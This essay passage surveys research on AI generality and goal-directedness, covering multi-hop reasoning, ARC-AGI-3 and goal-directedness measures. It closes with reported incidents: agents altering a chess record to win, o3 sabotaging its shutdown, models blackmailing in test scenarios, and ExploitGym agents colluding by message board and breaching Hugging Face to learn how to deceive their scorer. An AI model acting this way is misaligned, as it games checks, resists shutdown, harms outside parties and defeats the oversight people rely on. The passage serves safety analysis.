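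In the same study, however, Llama could join two invented facts without writing out its reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also join an invented fact to a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always joined the facts it recalled, it would have answered roughly 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%. So Llama could link facts it had learned separately, but it usually failed to.

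Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on single facts teaches a model to represent Hay in a form suited to outputting the name, which may be the wrong form for looking up Hay's birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for a similar explanation from a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if its training had included other questions that used the second fact as their second step. It always failed if that fact had appeared in training only on its own. For single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers had learned only to output it, not to use a bridge to look up something else.

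When Zhang and colleagues changed the model's design so that information passed through the same layers twice, the model did much better on the questions it had failed. Reusing the layers gives a model some of the benefit of writing down the bridge, but produces no text that people can read.

### Longer chains without written reasoning

Testing whether models can link real facts is harder because a model may have seen the question and its answer together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models linked the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

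*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning turned off. Each question drew on a chain of one to six facts (hops) from Wikidata, a public database, and counted only if the model knew every fact. When they had to rely on memory, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

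The same three models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. To keep the models from using memory, Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains. The models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. At six hops, Kimi's score fell to 29% and the other two did no better than chance. When the researchers restored the real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, the three scored 36–71% at six hops.

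A different test shows that even two hops in the prompt can be difficult. The models read a list of connections in a network of 50 to 60 points and had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They succeeded only 9–40% of the time, although they could name a direct neighbour almost every time. A random guess would be right about one time in seven. Each point has about three neighbours, and the model has to follow one of several branches without returning to a nearer point, whereas each relation in the Wikidata chains leads to a single answer, such as a film's director.

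*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an even more basic failure. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched three other people to them by shared birth year, and asked when one of those other people was born. Even models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% they would get by guessing. Rewording the prompt and changing the models' design in several ways made no difference. But the models that Detkov and colleagues tested could join two facts in a prompt, so this result is better evidence of how late the ability appears in training than of whether today's models have it.

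Training a model to join many facts internally may also require a lot of data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, but the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

Results for open models may understate what the strongest closed models can do. In informal tests on a couple of dozen hand-written questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often combine four or five facts without writing out its reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three. One suspected reason is that Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once, but these small tests don't establish the cause.

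The plan to tire a Go player has about four links: the call rings, the ringing wakes the player, lost sleep makes him tired, and tiredness leads to mistakes. A model that can write out its reasoning would have no trouble with this chain, and developers normally let agents do so. Difficulty with silent reasoning is therefore little protection against cross-domain plans. It does make overseers more likely to notice a plan, because a model that has to write down its steps leaves a record. Balesni and colleagues caution against relying on this, because the facts needed for a harmful plan may be in the prompt, where models combine them more easily.

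Two-hop questions are also an imperfect test of cross-domain reasoning. They may connect a song to a marriage or a person to a programming language, but they only require a model to recall facts. A planner also has to connect causes with effects and judge how likely each effect is. Success at two-hop questions does show that a model can use something it learned in one subject to recall something from another, and planning requires that ability too.

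### Facts that no document states

Developers might try to keep a model narrow by deleting a dangerous subject from its training text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could work out the missing information from hints scattered across other documents. They fine-tuned a language model on statements that each gave the distance between a known city and an unknown one, identified only by a code.

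A person with a map and a pair of compasses could locate an unknown city from its distances to enough known ones. If the city is about 340 kilometres from London, it could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also 880 kilometres from Berlin, only two places are possible. A distance of 1,050 kilometres from Madrid leaves only Paris.

The researchers then asked the model about the city without putting any of the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. It could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In another task, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. In a third, a model trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function and calculate its inverse. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

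This result differs from the failure to connect Russ to his wife's birthplace because the two kinds of training reward different things. A model that represents the unknown city as Paris can predict every distance more accurately, so training favours that representation. Connecting Russ to Showing would not have helped a model learn any of the separate facts about Russ and Hay. The later results from Detkov and colleagues also suggest that models cannot freely combine what they have learned, since the models often failed to connect two real facts they could recall separately.

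Removing a subject from the training data may not prevent a general model from learning about it. Leaving out data restricted the biological model Evo 2, but training data drawn from much of the web contains many more indirect references to whatever developers remove. A general model may infer some of the missing facts during training and work out others by reasoning in writing when a user asks.

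### Learning a game without instructions

In the examples so far, the models had been trained on text about the relevant subjects. General intelligence, as Arbital defines it, also requires learning domains that nobody built in. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of this ability, introduced its current test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small computer games that the foundation's own studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win.

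A player therefore has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed all its levels, so the figure does not mean that every person can solve every game.

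The score depends on how quickly a player learns as well as on whether it wins. If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap to limit the credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Thinking does not count as an action, so a system can deliberate for as long as it likes between moves.

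When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. This one is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

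Astra's notes recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions it still had to take, in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In a separate setup where it could also run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for the combat rules, then one to model the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that Astra was building a model of each game, since a player that only repeated moves that had worked would have no use for a program that predicts patrols.

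### Why another harness gave 99.9%

Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The main difference from the Standard harness is that the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so they still fit in the context window, a process called compaction. On the Standard harness, Astra loses anything it leaves out of its notes. If it has worked out what a lever does but its notes are unclear, it may have to test the lever again.

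OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% figure with Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It also notes that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score of 62.7%. The comparison with Sol was unfair, and 62.7% is the better figure to compare with March's 0.50%. But the adapter improves Astra's memory and contains no strategies for the games, so Astra still has to discover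 the rules.

A harness can have a much larger effect than that. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and one harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the score was 0.0% with or without the harness. People had supplied much of the method in that harness, and it worked only where it happened to fit the game. Astra's nearly perfect score covered a whole set of games that the foundation keeps private.

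At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that humans would still learn from fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could complete the games.

### The case for doubt

*ARC-AGI-3* makes a strong sceptical argument, written before Astra's results, that today's reasoning models do well only in domains that their training covers and where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. On this view, their reasoning is tied to their knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not. What looks like general ability would come from developers preparing a model for one domain after another.

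The foundation also believes that models learned its two earlier tests this way, whether or not their developers intended it. Those tests used coloured grids that models received as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although nothing in the prompt identified the test or the colour each number stood for. A developer could similarly generate thousands of small games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training, so they can't rule out that its developer did this.

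Training of that kind would make the score less impressive but would not fully explain it. Practice on other games might teach a model to experiment and keep good notes, but Astra would still have to learn the rules of each new game from a limited number of actions. The scope of what it learned is a more serious limitation. ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar", but does not claim that it has artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Much of the real world is less orderly, and a mistake there may be impossible to undo.

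The sceptical argument therefore still gives reason to doubt that language models can learn open-ended domains, such as running a business or handling an unfamiliar legal dispute. It no longer supports the general claim that they cannot learn an unfamiliar domain. AlphaGo could not have learned even one of these games unless its engineers had built and trained a new version.

### Learning within a session

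Astra's weights did not change as it played. What it learned about a maze was in its notes and retained reasoning, so a fresh copy given neither would have to start again. Learning within a session lasts only as long as the system keeps that information available. Lasting changes in what a system can do across sessions usually come from further training by its developers.

Drexler's proposal for AI services relies on separating learning from use, but language models blur this separation. A model with fixed weights can still learn the rules of a new game, or read a manual for an unfamiliar machine, and use what it learned in the same session. Models may even be better at linking knowledge they pick up this way, since Detkov and colleagues found that they combine facts in the prompt much more reliably than facts in memory.

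According to OpenAI, Astra can keep notes in Codex, the company's coding tool, after it runs out of room for the current text, and it can search its earlier messages and results. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that it planned to turn on by default. The notes can preserve the details of a long project, but the model has to find and reread them, and they do not give it the skill that further training might.

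Learning that lasts a single session may be enough for the argument about narrowness. A system that learns in the morning how a building's telephones work could use them that night, even if it would have forgotten everything by the following week. Lasting learning matters more for plans that take months or require practice. Developers also have more control over what an agent learns in a session, because deleting its notes is easier than removing knowledge from a trained model. They would have to find everything the agent had stored, including files and messages it could read later.

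## Do language models choose actions for their consequences?

A model that has read the manual for a building's telephones can work out which extension rings in which bedroom. This threatens a Go player's sleep only if the model calls the bedroom because it predicts that the player will then be a tired opponent, and if it still has the goal of winning when the match begins. Choosing actions for their consequences and having a lasting goal are the third and fourth of the five conditions. Both are hard to observe because a system that forecasts may behave exactly like one that repeats what worked before, or one that does what people usually do.

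### Predicting people who plan

Some people conclude that a language model merely imitates people who plan, because the first stage of its training rewards only prediction. In their view, a model with no trip to make writes "book the train first, then the hotel" because its training text contains many travel plans, and it continues the text as the people who wrote those plans would have.

Arbital replies that an AI that imitates a person who plans "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". This argument is persuasive when the plan is new. Suppose the heroine of a story learns, an hour before her sister's wedding, that the railway has cancelled her train. The only other people at the station are a vet with a horsebox and a man who owes her money. To predict what she does next, a model has to work out which of her options would get her to the church in time, as she would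 herself. The argument is much weaker for familiar situations. Thousands of people have described what to do about a missed flight, so a model can repeat the usual advice without working anything out.

Even when a language model works out which action would achieve a goal, the goal may belong to a character it is predicting. To predict a burglar's next move, the model has to work out what the burglar wants, but it will predict a nun's letter home just as readily. Whose goal it is matters while people only read the output, but much less once software acts on it. If an agent writes a burglar's next step and its tools carry it out, the victim is robbed whether the model wanted the theft or only predicted someone who did.

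Imitation does limit which plans a model is likely to produce. People can use a predictor as a planner by stating an outcome and asking what led to it, as in "She won the match because, the night before, she ...". The model then estimates P(X | Y), the probability of an action given the outcome, whereas a planner uses P(Y | X). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(X | Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) / P(Y).

The predictor's answer therefore depends on P(X), how often people do X, as well as on how well X works. In the earlier worked example, a late call raised the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.70, so a planner that cared only about winning would always call. Suppose that one player in a thousand would do such a thing. Among the winners, the share who called is

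0.001 × 0.70 / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.60) ≈ 0.0012.

A predictor that continues the sentence about the winner would propose the call about 12 times in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for players in general. Even a model that imitates only successful people stays close to what people normally do, which protects the opponent as long as most people are decent.

### What reward adds

Reinforcement learning can gradually remove this protection. Suppose developers let the predictor play many matches, train it to imitate only the ones it won, and repeat this with the new model. If nothing else changes, each round multiplies the odds of a call by 0.70/0.60. The odds start at 1 to 999, so after 45 rounds the model calls more often than not. This is pseudoconsequentialism, since the model never has to forecast anything. Real training methods differ from this sketch, and developers often penalise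 a model for moving too far from its starting point, which slows this change.

Rewards for long tasks extend the effect over many steps. An agent that repairs software may read files, edit them and run tests a hundred times before it receives a reward for a working program. Training strengthens the steps that occurred in successful attempts, so results that arrive much later shape the agent's early steps. But the agent may still be learning only a set of habits. For example, it can learn to run the tests before changing anything without foreseeing what they will show.

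There are also reasons to expect such training to produce forecasts. Software tasks vary, and a sequence of edits that repaired one program will usually fail on the next. Reasoning models also write before they act, so training can strengthen a habit of listing the options, predicting what each would do and choosing the best. A model that does this is forecasting, even though it learned the habit through trial and reward. However, it chooses an action for its consequences only if the forecast determines the choice, and a model might write a forecast and then do what it would have done anyway. Arbital suggests that an advanced system may also need to choose what to think about based on the results it expects, since time for thinking is limited.

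The difference between habits and forecasts matters most for actions that no one has tried. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the midnight call only if the model sometimes makes one during training. A system that forecasts the consequences of its actions could make its first call on the night of its first match.

### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, some people were reassured that language models did not seem to want anything. The models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023), by Nate Soares, one of Arbital's writers, argues that these are more or less the same fact. Long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in unexpected ways, so to finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to its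 original target. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", regardless of what happens inside the system or whether it feels anything. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue or the one its users asked for. If the target is different and the developers try to shut the system down, they become another obstacle to reaching it.

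A review posted beneath the essay accepts the connection but describes three ways things could still go well. A system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflict. Its desires could be structured internally so that they don't extend to deceiving its developers. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long tasks on their own. The reviewer also points out that investors and safety researchers are often talking about the same thing. When an investor complains that AI can't yet run a company, it lacks something that a safety researcher is glad not to see.

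Soares's first claim is close to a definition, and he says it seems almost tautological. It doesn't specify which part of a system has the goal. Suppose an ordinary program prompts a fresh copy of a language model each morning for the next step towards finishing a bridge, and includes a list of the latest problems. The combined system keeps working towards the bridge as problems arise, so it wants the bridge in Soares's sense. But each copy of the model has the goal only while it writes its reply, and anyone who can edit the file that states the goal can change it from a bridge to a tunnel. Such a system would meet the fourth condition, but people could find and change its goal much more easily than a goal inside the model.

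METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides indirect evidence that this kind of wanting has grown. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its January 2026 estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons.

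A long time horizon is decent evidence that a model can recover from setbacks. It is weak evidence of forecasting, because the score records only whether the model succeeded. A pure imitator that had learned from enough records of persistent engineers could also have a long horizon. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, and a model may finish the same work in minutes, so a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the model held a goal for 16 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where the agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong. Few people get such clear feedback when they run a business.

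*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes an attempt to measure persistence and adaptability separately with small artificial tests. In preliminary results, scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair real software. This correlation fits Soares's argument, but as with the benchmark correlations discussed earlier, it might exist only because newer models are better at both tests.

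### Having an ability and using it

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

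GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The tasks involve toy blocks described in text. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements have a standard deviation of 10% of the height, so a careful model would take several and average them. To find out how well each model can measure, the researchers also asked it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

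For example, two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.2 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.1, its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia extracts. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

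Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They did very well at building towers despite the interruptions. They seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain.

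Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the job, and the researchers ruled out the longer text as the explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and in how often they rebuilt a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

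But they measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those goals well. The score of a model that only imitates would depend on whom it imitated. If it copied a careful engineer, it would measure every block several times and could score close to 1 without predicting how the extra measurements would help the tower. The results are also old by the field's standards and include no reasoning models. The researchers tried some, but those models often invented the environment's replies.

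### A useless key

Behaviour alone can't always distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that has misread its situation, so researchers have also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Its moves were compared with the best ones, calculated by a standard algorithm. It made more mistakes when the maze was larger, had more walls or put the goal further away. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no measurable difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving right.

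When a locked door blocked the way, fetching the key was an instrumental goal, and the model fetched it and reached the final goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took that route 67% of the time. A forecast would have shown that the key made no difference. Keys are valuable in many games, and the model had probably learned that association in training. At least part of its key-fetching was therefore habit, although it looked like planning when there was a door.

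The researchers then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were rough, but they usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. About 58% of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves in the reconstructed maze. This suggests that the model was often trying to reach the goal but was wrong about where things were. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because many mistakes would be correct by chance even in a badly wrong reconstruction. In an empty room with the goal above and to the right, for example, two of the four possible moves are correct. The share was indeed highest, at up to 88%, in small and medium-sized mazes with few walls.

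Another network predicted the model's next ten moves from the same activity. Before the model reasoned in writing, this network got all of the first four moves right 13% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for random guesses among four directions. After the reasoning, it was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting the first four. The model's activity therefore contains some information about moves it has not yet made. The researchers have not shown that the model uses this information to choose its moves, since most of their results are correlations.

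A model that only imitates people might produce the same results. As Arbital's reply implies, a network might need an internal map and part of a route to predict accurately how a person would solve a maze. Evidence of an internal plan therefore suggests that a model does some planning, but it cannot show whether the model has a goal of its own.

### Points against shutdown

A system with a lasting goal should have reasonably consistent preferences, but one that imitates many people might not, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a model answers each question as one of three people, picked at random. The first prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, the second prefers coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and the third prefers cocoa to tea and tea to coffee. The model will choose tea over coffee two-thirds of the time, and it will choose coffee over cocoa and cocoa over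 tea just as often. A system with such preferences could keep trading one drink for another forever.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models make consistent trade-offs when the stakes concern the models themselves. A model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with instructions to get as many as possible. But choosing 3 also brings a bad consequence, such as shutdown, deletion, extra human oversight or less computing power, which the prompt rates from 0 (none) to 10. In a separate version, choosing 2 brings free time. The researchers repeated each question 50 times for every rating, with eight models and six kinds of consequence, for a total of 48 combinations.

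They fitted a curve to the share of answers that took all three points:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × *r*,

where *p* is the probability of choosing 3 and *r* is the rating. The model is equally likely to choose 3 or not when *r* = −β₀/β₁, which the researchers call the switching point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a switching point of 4.5 for deletion. It took the points until the possibility of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points as soon as there was any possibility of deletion, but ignored almost everything else.

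The rating had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five (10.4%) as coherent, meaning that the choices changed substantially and in one direction as the rating rose. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 (54.2%) showed none. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion is too strong for the design. A model that always takes three points, whatever the rating, could have a consistent preference for points and no objection to shutdown, but the researchers would record it as showing no trade-off. Their test for coherence is also strict. If a model's true probability of choosing 3 is one half, the share of 3s in 50 answers will typically vary by about 7 percentage points by chance. A single rise of that kind in an otherwise falling curve would make the pattern "unstable". Claude Sonnet 4.5's response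 to limits on its capabilities ranged from always choosing 3 to never choosing it, but it counted as weak because the pattern was "unstable".

A smooth curve would not rule out imitation either. If a model imitates people who would each give up the points at a different rating, its share of 3s will fall gradually as the rating rises, even though each person would switch abruptly. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded gradually to limits on its capabilities, the one combination that reached the researchers' highest category. An abrupt refusal to risk deletion could also come from imitating stories in which computers fear death.

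The researchers also asked whether the models avoided shutdown in order to earn points later. They added a sentence saying this was the final round, which should remove that reason, and repeated each question ten times. The models' answers changed in ways that did not fit a simple strategy of collecting as many points as possible over time. This is some evidence against forecasting in this game, but the original prompt did not mention later rounds, so a model that reasoned carefully had little reason to plan for them.

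### Systematic errors and erratic ones

If a model pursues the wrong goal over a long task, its failures should tend towards the same result each time. If it loses track of its goal, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to classify errors. They split the error as

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance of the model's average answer from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

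The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent.

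Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less erratic on easy questions but slightly more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless expect that capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would count as almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it rarely made mistakes, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply on the same page, one of the researchers agrees that the term confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply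 for AI safety, and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

This objection is right about the measure, which describes only how a model's errors divide between bias and variance. A very capable system could make few errors while pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. The tests also had well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think that training had given the models seriously wrong goals on those tests. A consistent mistake about chemistry usually means that the model doesn't know the chemistry. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often models pursue goals of their own, and the researchers worry that bias would dominate where developers train for a badly chosen goal.

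The finding about long reasoning is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

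In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks from scratch purely to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the optimiser was heading sooner than they learned to head there consistently. Each network continued from its own previous step, so a small error could lead it somewhere that its training examples did not cover, where its next error might be larger. One would therefore expect an imitator to fail erratically on long tasks, but a planner with poor memory could fail in the same way.

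Variance tends to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of its goal at each step and never recovers. It has a 37% chance of still pursuing the goal after 100 steps, and less than 1% after 500. If it instead has a 50% chance of recovering at each step after it loses track, it will be on track about 98% of the time, however long the task lasts. Averaging many attempts also reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini, but an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again. It has to notice that it has strayed and return to its target, which is the behaviour Soares calls wanting. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train this ability into agents, even though it would also help an agent keep pursuing a harmful goal.

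Current agents don't need a stable goal of their own to choose actions for their consequences. The user's instruction can stay in the text that the model reads at every step, so an agent that strays can return to it. A goal in the prompt could therefore guide an agent through an afternoon-long plan, even if the model's preferences change from one conversation to the next.

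## Have language-model agents left their task's domain to reach its goal?

An agent that can work toward a goal for hours has time to look for ways of reaching it that nobody had in mind. Agents have done this in experiments since 2025 and against real companies and people in 2026. But an agent can exceed its permission without leaving its domain. If it is told to break into one computer and breaks into another, it is still using the same kind of knowledge. It leaves the domain only if its plan depends on a different kind, such as what a person fears or how an office makes decisions. Incident reports mostly record broken permissions, but the argument about narrowness depends on which kinds of knowledge each plan combined.

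### Winning at chess by other means

In a 2025 experiment, researchers told language-model agents to win against a chess engine far too strong for them. The agents entered their moves on a computer that also stored the game's record, and some altered the record instead of playing better. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often did this without any hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before acting, did it only after the researchers told them in the prompt that normal play would not work.

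This plan crosses a boundary that AlphaGo could not. It combines the chess judgement that the engine will win with the knowledge that the game is also a file on a computer. But it links the two domains only once, and it requires no knowledge of people.

The agents were told to win, but not that the win had to be fair, although a person would have understood that. Habit may also have contributed, since agents trained to repair software learn to inspect the files around them and edit whatever stops a test from passing. The effect of the prompt is more informative, because telling GPT-4o that normal play would fail told it nothing about files but gave it less reason to expect a win from normal play. A system that compares its options would respond as GPT-4o did, though the prompt may also have served as an invitation to cheat.

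In another test, OpenAI's o3 worked through mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down, with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. It sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The behaviour resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, but training that rewards solved problems could teach a model to prevent interruptions without the model predicting what being switched off would mean.

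### A secret placed where the model will find it

The blackmail tests mentioned earlier come closer to a midnight telephone call. In the best-known version, a model handling email for a fictional company learns from the messages that someone is about to replace it and is hiding an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair unless he changes his mind, although the prompt doesn't suggest blackmail. The plan uses knowledge of marriage, shame, office authority and the model's own situation, almost none of which is technical.

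Critics object that the researchers contrived the scenario to tempt the model. The secret and the deadline appear in the same few messages, and the story rules out most ordinary ways to object. A model trained on many thrillers may just be continuing the story as a thriller would. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the rate of blackmail in these tests as a forecast. If a model blackmails in 20% of such scenarios, and one office deployment in a million resembles them, the rate in use would be one in five million. Nobody knows the real fraction of deployments that resemble the tests. The objection is much weaker against the claim that models can form such plans. Even to write a convincing blackmailer, a model has to work out what the victim fears and what he would give up to avoid it.

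Simulations other than the blackmail scenarios have also produced bad behaviour. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulated environments and found concerning behaviour from all of them, though it judged none "egregiously misaligned".

### Attacking a company to find out how a test is marked

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI then gave outside investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. The investigators were two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

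In each task, the agent had to use one named flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions said that no other method would count. But the makers of the test had unintentionally included programs where the named flaw can't be used to reach the flag, an estimated 30–40% of the total. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

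Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the named flaw. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They therefore attacked Hugging Face to search for records of other attempts at the test, trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

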